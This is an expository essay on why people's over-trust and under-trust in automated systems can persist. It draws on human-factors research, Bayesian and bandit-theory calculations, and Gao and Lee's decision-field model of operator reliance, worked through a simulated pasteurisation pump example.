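# Why over-trust and under-trust in automated systems can persist, and what evidence corrects them

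## The claim and the terms it uses

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Most of it leaves people some choice about whether to use it. Pilots can disengage an autopilot, and plant operators can usually run a pump by hand. Psychologists and engineers have found that trust explains a good deal of this choice, since people tend to use the systems they trust and reject the ones they don't. Some researchers in the field argue that a mistaken level of trust can sustain itself, because people who trust a system too little or too much behave in ways that keep them from seeing evidence against their view.

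Take an operator in a milk pasteurisation plant, where an automatic controller sets the speed of a pump. One morning the controller develops a fault and gets the flow wrong on four runs out of ten. The operator switches it off and takes over by hand, which is a sensible thing to do. That night a technician repairs the fault, and from then on the controller would get 95 runs in a hundred right. The operator, who manages about 80, never hears about the repair. The pump runs well enough under manual control, and nothing that happens in the control room gives any hint of how the controller would have done. A year later the operator still thinks of it as the thing that fails four times in ten. (The figures are invented. The plant is a common laboratory task in this field, in the form of a computer simulation.)

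### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour, such as letting the controller run the pump. Earlier authors had used "trust" for the attitude, for the willingness to act on it, and sometimes for the resulting state of being at risk. Lee and See separate these using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

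Trusting an automated system is different from using it. An operator may trust a controller but not have time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Other operators knowingly let performance suffer for a while to learn how the system behaves, which Lee and See call exploratory behaviour. If trust simply meant use, the claim that people don't use what they don't trust would be true by definition, and there would be nothing to test.

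Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, treat trust as a probability. Reliability, *R*, is the probability that the system does a task correctly under the conditions at hand, and trust, *T*, is the user's estimate of *R*. Calibration is the match between the two, so over-trust means *T* > *R* and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", means *T* < *R*. The user's actual ability at the task is *M*, and self-confidence, *S*, is the user's estimate of *M*. In this model, the user relies on the system when *T* > *S* and does the task by hand when *T* < *S*. For the pump operator after the repair, *R* is 0.95, *T* is 0.6, and *M* and *S* are both about 0.8. Because *T* is lower than both *R* and *S*, the operator under-trusts the controller and leaves it off.

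Nobody can observe *T* directly, so Okamura and Yamada also give a definition based on behaviour. Over-trust then means that the user relies on the system (*T* > *S*) but would do better alone (*M* > *R*), and under-trust is the reverse. This definition is probably more useful for deciding when to warn someone, but it covers a slightly different set of people. A user who trusts a system at 0.9 when it deserves 0.85, and correctly rates their own work at 0.7, over-trusts it only in the first sense, since relying on it is still the right choice. The second definition can also class a user's misjudgement of their own ability as over-trust. A user who correctly rates a system at 0.7 but rates their own work at 0.6 when it is really 0.8 will rely on the system, though they would do better alone. The argument about self-sustaining error concerns what people believe about the system, so it requires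 the first definition.

People's self-confidence can also be mistaken. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own earlier behaviour and therefore performed exactly as well as they did. They also cite a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

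Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and automation*, provide the standard names for the behaviour that goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they report that false alarms are a common cause. Their third term, abuse, is for designers and managers who automate a job without regard to the effect on the people left in it. Lee and See give real examples of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

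As a rule of thumb, over-trust goes with misuse and under-trust with disuse, though misuse and disuse can also have causes other than trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, describes the field as using trust to explain both overreliance and resistance to use. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) gives another cause, which is that operators may not recognise that they can choose between an automatic and a manual option. An operator who doesn't know the controller has an "on" switch will disuse it regardless of how much they trust it.

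### What the claim says

The claim concerns a user who trusts an automated system too much or too little. Correcting that trust takes evidence about how reliable the system is. The evidence the user gets depends on whether they rely on the system and, when they do, how closely they check its output against independent information. Both depend on how much they currently trust it. If their behaviour at that level of trust turns up nothing that conflicts with it, neither the trust nor the behaviour changes.

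This can happen to a rational user. The pump operator's estimate of 0.6 was correct when the operator formed it, but it later went out of date, and the operator had no way of noticing.

The size of the error matters less than whether the operator's estimate of the controller is above or below their self-confidence. If the operator remembered the controller as right three times in four, the error would be smaller, but they would still leave it off because 0.75 is below their self-confidence of 0.8. Suppose their own work got worse, perhaps because the plant switched to a product that is harder to control, and their self-confidence dropped to 0.5. The controller would then seem the better choice, even at a remembered 0.6. The operator would turn it on and discover within a few dozen runs that it works, so the error would end even though the controller had not changed.

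Distrust can also end in other ways. A colleague may mention the repair, the operator may try the controller out of curiosity, or a supervisor may insist on it. The claim therefore holds only under certain conditions, and how often they occur is an empirical question. It holds best where people can see a system work only by using it, where they don't hear about other users' experience, and where trying the system seems risky or laborious.

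### Where it comes from

The idea grew out of work by the psychologist Bonnie Muir, who in the 1980s and 1990s applied theories of trust between people to machines. She expected trust in a machine to develop as trust between partners was thought to, starting from predictable behaviour and ending in something like faith. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested her model in two experiments with a simulated process-control task. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and controlled the process themselves when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to others in the same component, but not to independent components. The stages of trust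 did not follow the order Muir expected. Lee and See report that faith mattered early, when operators had a written description of the automation's purpose but little experience of using it. A user's initial trust can therefore come from what somebody told them, and it determines whether they gain any experience with the automation.

FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II* lists one replication of these experiments, published in 2021 by Lee and colleagues (a different Lee), and records it as failed because the patterns in the new data did not match the originals. That is a reason to put less weight on the 1996 results, including the link between trust and use. It weakens the argument about evidence less, because whether an operator can see an idle controller at work depends on the equipment, not on how trust correlates with use. Other studies also support the premise that trust guides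 reliance. In Lee and Moray's 1994 study, for instance, operators leaned towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low.

Lee and See combined these ideas into a loop. People probably won't use a system they don't trust, so they have little information about what it can do, and their trust is unlikely to grow. Crediting Muir and Moray, Lee and See write that in most cases people have to rely on automation before their trust in it can rise. They also apply the loop to high trust. Operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep rising despite occasional faults that nobody catches.

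How much a user must rely on automation to see how well it performs depends on what the automation does. Some systems gather information, for example by highlighting possible targets on a display, and a user can judge the highlights without acting on them. Other systems carry out actions, such as controlling a pump. Lee and See point out that an operator who has taken over the pump cannot see what the controller would have done. They suggest this may be one reason trust did not fully recover after the automation's reliability improved in a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray.

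The loop may also explain why people differ so much. Two operators might start with nearly the same trust, one just above the level needed to turn the controller on and the other just below it. The first turns it on, watches it work and comes to trust it much more, while the second takes manual control and may even lose trust. Lee and See think that such small initial differences could explain some of the large individual differences found in experiments, as well as people's tendency to settle into fully automatic or fully manual control. They suggest a similar explanation for an experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis, in which people who first used a system while it was unreliable continued to trust and use it less after it improved. Lee and See qualify each explanation with "may", which seems right because both were proposed after the fact.

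Okamura and Yamada write that users can recalibrate their trust only in response to new evidence, while "no new evidence can be learned without changing the current behavior first". They call this a dilemma, argue that something new has to trigger the change, and built a system of warnings to do so. They credit the point to a 2003 literature review by Adams, Bruyn and Houde for Defence Research and Development Canada, the Canadian military's research agency.

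"No new evidence" is too strong if taken literally. Lee and See's "limited information" is more accurate, because people who have never used a system, or have stopped using it, can still learn about it through reputation and gossip. In one study that Lee and See cite, frequent false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowdown.

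### Slow trust and ignored evidence

Two other ideas sit close to this one, and the same behaviour can look like an example of any of them.

One is that trust changes slowly. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia, so it takes time to fall after a fault and to recover after a repair. A first-order differential equation describes this change fairly well, with the gap between present trust and the level the evidence supports shrinking by a constant fraction in each equal period of time. Suppose the pump operator could watch the repaired controller at work, and the gap shrank to 37% of its size every ten runs (another invented figure). Trust would start at 0.6, pass the operator's self-confidence of 0.8 by the ninth run, and keep rising towards 0.95. But an operator who has switched the controller off sees no runs, so the gap doesn't shrink, however much time passes.

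Incomplete recovery after a repair, as in Lee and Moray's study, could mean that operators had stopped looking at the system's performance, or that they were still looking but the session ended too soon. An experiment that stops early can't easily distinguish these explanations. Muir and Moray's finding that trust mostly changed little with experience is ambiguous in the same way. An experiment could separate the two by showing the same evidence of the system's performance to users who rely on it and users who don't, then checking whether the difference in recovery disappears.

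The other idea is that people disregard evidence they already have. Researchers call one form of this automation bias, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. The pump operator, by contrast, got no new information and would presumably have made good use of any. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, by Dalhousie University researchers, describes a similar case, in which users who had stopped assessing an improving system and got no feedback on its performance would have no idea it was improving.

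The remedies differ accordingly. More information helps someone who has none, but may do nothing for someone who is overlooking information already on the screen. The paper that states the dilemma most sharply also contains a plausible example of overlooking. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, participants who got no warnings kept relying on a drone's automatic inspections while an indicator in the corner of the display showed that its reliability had dropped. The example is ambiguous, though, because the participants never learned whether any given inspection was correct, and Okamura and Yamada suspect that they noticed the indicator without working out what it meant for the task.

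## Why under-trust and over-trust persist for different reasons

The pump operator never learns of the repair because the controller stays off. An operator who trusts a bad controller too much leaves it running all day, and could compare its work with the right answer at any time. If their trust stays too high, there must be a different reason, so the claim that errors of trust sustain themselves needs separate arguments for under-trust and over-trust.

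For under-trust it goes like this:

1. A user trusts a system less than it deserves, and less than they trust themselves.
2. People don't use a system that they trust less than themselves.
3. People who don't use a system can't see how well it performs.
4. Trust doesn't change without new evidence.
5. So the user's trust stays too low, and they go on not using the system.

And for over-trust:

1. A user trusts a system more than it deserves, and more than they trust themselves.
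2. People use such a system, and they rarely check its output.
3. Without a check, people seldom notice an error.
4. An error that nobody notices doesn't lower trust.
5. So the user's trust stays too high, and they go on using the system without checking it.

An under-trusting user has no observations of the system. An over-trusting user has many, but can't tell the good outputs from the bad ones and may not know how well they would have done alone.

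### The premises about under-trust

People generally seem to avoid using machines they distrust, perhaps more consistently than they avoid relying on people they distrust. Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of the pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust was more closely related to whether participants handed over control when they thought they were delegating to a machine.

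An operator who distrusts a controller may still use it for easy runs, and will then learn something about it, but not necessarily what they need to know. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which deals with AI systems that explain their outputs, ties calibration to what a system can do under the conditions its users encounter. Fifty good runs on an easy product give little evidence of how the controller will handle a hard one.

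People also go back to things they distrust. In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (2021), 44 participants recruited online played 120 rounds of a game with three partners. Half thought the partners were people and half thought they were computer algorithms, but the experimenters had scripted all three. The partners differed only in how often they were available. One was available every round, one about every third round and one about every sixth. In each round, participants divided 40 points between themselves and the partners, and the game multiplied any points sent by four. For the first 70 rounds, each partner returned three quarters of the result, so a participant who sent one point got three back. After round 70, all three partners returned, on average, only what the participant had sent. Participants responded by trusting their old favourites less and trying to build trust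 with partners they had previously distrusted.

This counts against the premise, but in the later rounds of the game participants got back an average of one point for each point they sent, so they lost nothing on average by giving a partner a second chance. The pump operator, who rates the controller at 0.6 and their own work at 0.8, expects to lose a fifth of a good run each time they test the controller. The participants also had a reason to try other partners, because the ones they trusted had let them down, while an operator whose manual control is going well has no such reason to try the controller.

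The same experiment is relevant to the premise that trust doesn't change without new evidence. The model behind it predicts that trust declines slightly whenever a partner is unavailable, even if the partner has done nothing wrong. Such a decline would not bring an under-trusting user any closer to trying the system again. Time alone might bring people back to a system they had rejected if distrust faded in the same way, but the prediction is about trust declining.

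The argument applies to mode-dependent systems, such as the pump controller, whose performance people can see only while the system is in use. It fails for an aid that displays its advice to everyone, because people can see how the aid performs even when they don't use it.

### One failure can be enough

To see how easily a sensible user could get stuck, suppose someone knows they do a task correctly 70% of the time alone, and is considering an aid they have little experience with. A standard way to describe their belief about the aid's reliability is a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* stands for the successes the user has in mind and *b* for the failures. Its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the user's trust. Each success they see adds one to *a*, and each failure adds one to *b*.

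Suppose the user's belief is Beta(4,1), which someone with no initial opinion, Beta(1,1), would hold after seeing three successes. Its mean is 4/5, or 0.80, which is above 0.70, so the user tries the aid. If it fails, the belief becomes Beta(4,2), with a mean of 4/6, or 0.67. The user now expects to do better alone and goes back to working by hand. They get no further evidence about the aid, so their trust stays at 0.67 for good.

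If the aid is 90% reliable, it will fail on the first trial for one in ten of these users. They give up after that single try, and from then on each gets 20 fewer tasks right in every hundred than they could have. Users whose first trial succeeds may still stop later. One success followed by two failures, for example, gives Beta(5,3), with a mean of 0.63, which is low enough for the user to stop. In total, about 14% of users eventually abandon an aid that is much more accurate than they are.

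The trap depends on the user having little evidence about the aid. A user whose belief is Beta(40,10) also has a trust of 0.80, but one failure lowers it only to 0.78. The chance that this user ever stops using the same aid is a few in a million at most.

If the original user, with the same Beta(4,1) belief, gets an aid that is only 50% reliable, their trust of 0.80 is far too high. But if they can see whether each output is right, they usually stop using the aid soon. Half of such users stop after the first trial, 92% stop within ten, and the average is about four trials. Their beliefs can still be wrong when they stop. Someone who stops after one failure rates the aid at 0.67 when its actual reliability is 0.50, but this error does no harm because they no longer use the aid.

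Both users follow the same rule and learn in the same way, but using a bad aid produces evidence against it, while not using a good aid produces no evidence that it is good.

### When nobody checks

An over-trusting user recovers this quickly only when every outcome is visible, but errors are often hidden, and users have to check to find them. A translation, for example, can read smoothly and still be wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the original language has to ask someone who does.

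Suppose 2% of an aid's outputs are wrong and the user checks 5% of all outputs at random. If a check always exposes an error, the chance of finding one on any given use is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. The user will find the first error after 1,000 uses on average, compared with 50 if they checked everything. By then, they will have missed an average of 19 other errors.

The user's conclusion depends on how they count. Over those 1,000 uses they found one error in about 50 checks, which is a fair estimate of the true rate. But someone who assumes that every output is fine unless they find an error has seen one error in 1,000. They will put the aid's reliability at 99.9% when it is 98%, and more experience won't help, because their estimate settles at the wrong value. If they would get 99% right by hand, they will keep using an aid that is less accurate than they are, because its track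 record looks better than their own.

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse a similar problem, in which a seller knows that one of two demand curves describes their customers, but not which. In one example, the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so the seller can observe every customer's decision without learning which curve is correct. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who always picks the price that looks best for the next customer can settle on this price and stop learning.

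An unchecked output is uninformative in the same sense if it looks the same whether the aid is good or bad. In the pricing model, a seller who always keeps some minimum distance from the uninformative price learns exponentially fast which curve is true. This suggests that the user of an aid could correct mistaken trust by always checking at some minimum rate, however well things seem to be going.

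That matters because, according to the argument about over-trust, users check less as their trust rises. Suppose a new user always checks the first output, and each use without a discovered error cuts the chance of checking the next one by a twentieth, from 100% to 95%, then about 90%, and so on. After 100 uses, the chance is down to 0.6%. A user who never finds an error will make only about 20 checks in total, however long they keep the aid. If 2% of outputs are wrong, about 67% of users who follow this pattern will never find an error.

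If checking declines more slowly, so that a user checks the *n*th output with probability 1/*n*, they are certain to find an error eventually, because the expected number of checks grows without limit. But their chance of finding one in the first million uses is only about 25%, so the slower decline makes little practical difference. A fixed minimum rate of checking works far better. A user who checks 5% of outputs finds the first error after about 1,000 uses on average.

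Both of these curves are invented, and the evidence that trust reduces checking is too weak to support the argument. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports that people monitored less when they trusted more, but this finding comes from the experiments with the failed replication. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. If so, busy users may stop checking a system regardless of how much they trust it, and users with nothing else to do may keep checking a system they trust. The premise that trust reduces checking probably holds best for people with too much to do.

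Checking outputs also won't catch every error. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where the user misses something important that the system didn't flag. A user can find false alarms by checking every alarm, but to find what the system missed, they'd have to search everything that raised no alarm, which may be nearly all the material.

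An over-trusting user may also lack evidence of their own performance. Someone who judges an aid correctly but underrates their own ability may rely on the aid when they would do better alone. This counts as over-trust only under Okamura and Yamada's behavioural definition. While they rely on the aid, they don't see how well they would have done alone, so nothing corrects the mistake. Under-trust can persist in the same way, except that the option the user leaves untested is the aid.

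### Can it be rational to stop?

Whether it is irrational for a user to give up on a good aid after one failure depends on how often they will face the task again. Even if trying the aid again seems unwise for today's task alone, the trial could show that the aid is good, and the benefits in later tasks could far outweigh any initial loss.

The standard model for this trade-off is the two-armed bandit. A gambler faces two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown chances of paying out and chooses which to play each time. With each play, the gambler collects whatever that machine pays and learns something about it, but nothing about the other one. For the user of an automated aid, one slot machine represents using the aid and the other represents working alone.

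The user in the example is "greedy", which in this literature means always picking the option with the higher estimate. Greedy choice easily goes wrong. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) covers a gambler who plays each machine once and then always plays the one with the better average. If one machine fails on its first play and the other succeeds, the gambler never returns to the first, because its average stays at zero and the other's always stays above zero. Someone who compared a 90% reliable aid with their own 70% reliability in this way would permanently reject the aid 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7).

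*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) points out that when one option has a known payoff, a rule based only on current beliefs will always select that option again once it has selected it. Selecting the known option doesn't change any beliefs, so the next choice is the same.

Under-trust can persist without anything unusual happening later. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that greedy choice can get permanently stuck on a "decoy" option. This happens if early results from the other options are misleading and later results from the decoy stay close to its true average. The second condition is what we would normally expect. So for the user who works at 70%, a bad first impression of the aid is enough to keep them from trusting it, provided their own work then goes as usual.

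All of these choosers ignore the value of learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who takes it into account. The seller chooses among a few prices, cares about future profits (though less than about present ones) and follows the best possible policy. As Harrison and colleagues summarise the result, even this seller isn't certain to learn the truth about demand. Economists call this incomplete learning, which Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, define as a positive chance of choosing the best option only finitely many times, even with unlimited time. Exploring means giving up some profit now for a possible gain later, and after enough bad results the expected gain no longer makes up for the loss.

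So stopping can be rational, but stopping after one failure usually isn't. A number called the Gittins index puts a value on exploring. For someone choosing between an uncertain option and one with a known success rate, it is the known rate at which they should be indifferent between the two. *The Gittins Index* (2025) applies it to coins with unknown chances of landing heads, where the player's belief about a coin changes only when they flip it, and this is also the situation of the user with the aid. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) gives values for a patient decision-maker, along with a related index for people with a limited number of tries left. For a user who starts at Beta(4,1) and sees only failures, they are:

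| Uses still to come | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed end, each use worth 1% less than the one before | 0.853 | 0.770 | 0.695 |
| 80 | 0.842 | 0.757 | 0.681 |
| 40 | 0.812 | 0.721 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.500 |

The user should keep trying the aid while the index is above 0.70, the user's success rate without it. With one use left, there is nothing to gain from learning, so the index equals the user's trust and the user should stop after one failure. With 40 or more uses left, the user should stop only after a third straight failure. A 90% reliable aid fails on all of its first three uses once in a thousand times. Longer unlucky sequences add slightly to that, but a rational, patient user's total chance of wrongly giving up stays below 1%, compared with 14% for the greedy user.

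The index is a limited guide to real decisions. It treats every failure as equally bad, but a user whose failed trial could ruin a batch of milk has reason to be more cautious. It also assumes that the aid's reliability is fixed, but the pump controller's reliability changed while it was off. Bandit theorists call such an option restless, and the proof that the Gittins index gives the best policy doesn't cover restless options.

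If a system may have changed, it is worth retesting from time to time. The pump operator gets 80% of runs right and the unrepaired controller gets 60%, so ten test runs on it would mean two fewer good runs on average. If the technician has repaired it, the operator gains an average of 0.15 good runs each time from then on, which makes up for a loss of two good runs within 14 runs. It was sensible to switch the controller off, but probably not to leave it off for a year without testing it, unless the operator had good reason to think nobody would ever fix it.

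The same reasoning applies to a user who stops checking. Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes 100. At the true error rate of 2%, each check saves two minutes on average. A user who believes the rate is 0.1% expects a check to save only six seconds. Given that belief, not checking is the right decision, but it also keeps the user from finding out that the belief is wrong. The only remaining reason to check would be to test the belief, and people, like many algorithms, may overlook that reason. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* describes a bandit problem in which one arm never has the highest expected reward, but playing it speeds up learning about the others. Many bandit algorithms never choose that arm because they rank arms by expected reward and ignore the value of information.

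### Evidence that comes without a decision to look for it

The argument so far assumes that users learn only from what they choose to use or check. Evidence can also reach them in other ways, which weaken the argument to different extents.

A display can show what an idle system would have done. If the system gives advice, this removes most under-trust, because the user can work alone and then compare the aid's answer with the correct one. The user who gave up at Beta(4,2) needs to see only one success to start using the aid again, because that success moves their estimate to Beta(5,2), which has a mean of 0.71. A display helps less if the system acts. It might show that the controller would have run the pump faster, but the operator would need a simulation they trust to know what the flow would then have been. For over-trust, a display helps only if it contains information that the system's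 errors can't corrupt and the user pays attention to it. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, some participants ignored an accurate reliability indicator.

Other users are not always a dependable source of evidence. Banihashem and colleagues model customers who arrive one at a time and see every earlier customer's choice and its result before choosing. Even with all this information, the whole population can abandon the better option, because once everyone avoids it there are no new results to share. The chance of this does not fall to zero as more customers arrive. A small share of optimists helps a great deal. They judge an option by the top of the range that the evidence allows, so they keep trying options that others have dropped.

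Under-trust can persist even when everyone experiments a little and shares their experience. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) lets each person make several decisions in a row, which gives them some reason to explore for their own benefit. Its examples include people who use an AI system and share their experiences, and drivers with an autopilot. Failure is still typical, in the sense that it has a positive chance of happening for any fixed number of decisions per person, and the average loss grows in proportion to time. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins also suggest treating a new burst of activity by the same person as a new person. If that is right, the result covers an operator who tries a few things at the start of each shift but doesn't plan beyond that shift. So shared experience undermines the claim about under-trust only where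 some people keep using the system for reasons of their own.

Sharing reports does more to correct over-trust, because the people who share a system are all using it. If 100 people each check 5% of an aid's outputs and report what they find, the group will discover its first error after about ten uses each, instead of the 1,000 that one person would need alone. But everyone may leave the checking to everyone else. Economists who model groups of experimenters find a similar problem, in which each person prefers to let the others explore.

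Accidents limit how long over-trust can last, because they reveal errors that nobody checked for. Suppose that one error in 20 has consequences nobody could miss. A user who checks 5% of outputs would then learn of the first error after about 513 uses instead of 1,000. That is still a long wait, and the error can be disastrous. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and didn't take control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Accidents probably make under-trust worse, because a person who has stopped using a system may well hear about its crashes, but nobody tells them when it works normally.

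Under-trust can't keep people from using an aid while its use is compulsory. If a supervisor orders the user at Beta(4,2) to try a 90% reliable aid once more, there is a 90% chance that the user will go back to relying on it. Firmer beliefs take longer to change. If the pump operator's estimate of 0.6 rests on ten runs, six of them good, they would need 11 good runs in a row before the controller looked better than their own 0.8.

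To correct over-trust, people have to be made to take over from the system instead. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control to operators from time to time can prevent complacency, and its computer model reproduces the effect. Manual work also shows people how well they do alone, which they can't learn while the system does everything. But it doesn't show them the system's past mistakes, so an operator could come back from a manual shift with a much better idea of their own ability and the same inflated opinion of the system.

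## A computational model of trust that depends on use

The user who gives up on an aid after one failure simply compares two estimates and picks the higher. Real operators are slower, and they don't change their minds every time one estimate overtakes the other. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a model with both features. It also includes the loop that Lee and See had described in words, in which operators' choices determine what they see next. Because the model is quantitative, it can show how long under-trust should last after a repair and which assumptions that answer depends on.

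### From one decision to many

The model builds on decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. The theory describes a person choosing between two options, whose attention keeps moving among the possible outcomes. Each thought favours one option or the other, and these small influences add up to a preference. When the preference for one option crosses a threshold, the person chooses it.

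Gao and Lee illustrate this with invented payoffs. Automatic control loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if the fault is on the manual side. Manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. Someone who gives 60% of their attention to a fault in the automation values automatic control at −100 and manual control at +40, so their preference moves 140 points towards manual, though their attention may shift a moment later.

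The original theory covers a single decision, but a plant operator makes many, and each affects the next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that carry over between decisions. They also changed the formula so that preference, given enough time, settles at the actual difference in capability between the automation and the operator.

### The equations

The model separates trust from the user's estimate of how well the automation works, whereas Okamura and Yamada treat the two as one. The estimate is a belief, and trust is an attitude that follows the belief with some delay. Each step of the model runs as follows.

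1. **Belief.** If the user can see how the automation performs, their belief *B* moves towards its actual capability *C*:

   *B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*₁) × [*C*(*n* − 1) − *B*(*n* − 1)]

   If they can't see it, their belief moves back towards whatever they believed at the start:

   *B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*₀) × [*B*(0) − *B*(*n* − 1)]

   The user's belief about their own manual capability follows the same two equations.

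2. **Trust and self-confidence.** Trust *T* moves part of the way towards the belief about the automation:

   *T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*) + noise

   Self-confidence, *SC*, does the same with the belief about manual capability.

3. **Preference.** This is the difference between the two: *P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*).

4. **Choice.** The user switches to automatic control when *P* rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when *P* falls below −θ. Anywhere in between, they carry on with what they were doing.

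5. **Information.** The choice determines what the user can see, and therefore which belief equation applies at the next step.

The parameter *b*₁ represents how clearly the display shows performance. When *b*₁ = 1, the belief matches the latest capability at once, and when *b*₁ = 10, it closes a tenth of the gap per step. *b*₀ sets how fast an unsupported belief returns to its starting point. The noise represents all other moment-to-moment influences on trust, such as wandering attention.

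The model's extended equations contain no payoffs, so risk can enter only through the threshold, which Gao and Lee say should be higher when a decision is important or dangerous. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) states that the model accounts for risk through expected payoffs, but this is true only of the original theory.

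### Photocopiers and radar

Step 5 depends on the kind of automation. Gao and Lee's example of mode-dependent automation is a photocopier's automatic sorter, which people can judge only when they use it. Air traffic radar is mode-independent because controllers can always observe how it is working, even when they don't accept its information.

Systems that gather information tend to be mode-independent, while systems that carry out actions tend to be mode-dependent. Manual control can also be mode-dependent, in which case the operator's self-confidence drifts back towards its initial level while the automation is on.

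### A fault, a repair and a return

For example, suppose a user's manual capability and self-confidence both stay at 0.7. The automation's capability is 0.9, and the user has used it long enough for belief and trust to reach 0.9 as well. Let *s* = 0.5, *b*₁ = 2 and θ = 0.05, with no noise.

The automation then develops a fault, and its capability falls to 0.3 for two trials. After the first, the user's belief drops to 0.6 and their trust to 0.75. Preference is still slightly positive, so they leave the automation on. After the second, belief is 0.45, trust is 0.6 and preference is −0.1. Because preference is now below −0.05, the user switches to manual, just as the automation's capability recovers to 0.9.

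The user switches back only if their trust exceeds 0.75, which is their self-confidence plus the threshold. The table gives their trust in three cases. In the first, they can still see the automation's performance. In the other two, they can't, and *b*₀ is 50. These two cases differ only in what the user believed before first using the automation.

| Trials since switching to manual | Performance visible | Hidden, initial belief 0.9 | Hidden, initial belief 0.6 |
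|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.530 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0.713 | 0.499 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 0.778 (switches back) | 0.488 | 0.475 |
| 10 | | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 20 | | 0.593 | 0.498 |
| 50 | | 0.733 | 0.544 |
| 56 | | 0.752 (switches back) | 0.551 |
| Long run | | | 0.600 (never switches back) |

A user who can watch the automation returns to it three trials after the repair. If its performance is hidden, trust keeps falling at first because it lags behind belief, which the fault lowered. Trust then rises slowly, and a user whose initial belief was 0.9 returns after 56 trials. A user whose initial belief was 0.6 never returns, even though both had the same experience with the automation and stopped using it at the same time.

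In the middle column, the user returns to the automation because their first impression happened to be favourable, not because of the repair. They have seen no good runs, and the equations would give the same 56 trials without the repair. An initial belief of 0.8 would delay the return to 98 trials, and one of 0.75 or less would keep the user on manual permanently.

The conclusion that such a user never tries the automation again also depends on leaving out the noise. Gao and Lee's simulations used a threshold of 0.27, which implies noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both trust and self-confidence. With these values, a user whose trust has settled at 0.6 and whose self-confidence is 0.7 would be over the threshold by chance at about 1% of updates. They would probably try the automation again within a few hundred updates and soon find that it works. So in the full model, even the worst-placed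 user eventually escapes under-trust through a chance fluctuation.

### How well the model fits, and what it was fitted to

The data came from an experiment by See, Lee's co-author on the 2004 review, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials over three days. On the second and third days, they completed six trials without faults, then ten in which either the automatic or the manual control had faults that grew steadily larger. Some operators heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise.

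Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of these trials and compared how much of each trial real and simulated operators spent in automatic mode. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance, depending on the sound and on which kind of fault came first. It also reproduced the operators' strong tendency to spend a whole trial in one mode. Its trust curves followed the operators' ratings fairly closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. The fit for self-confidence was less consistent, with a correlation of only 0.47 in one condition, mostly because one participant's confidence collapsed when the fault began.

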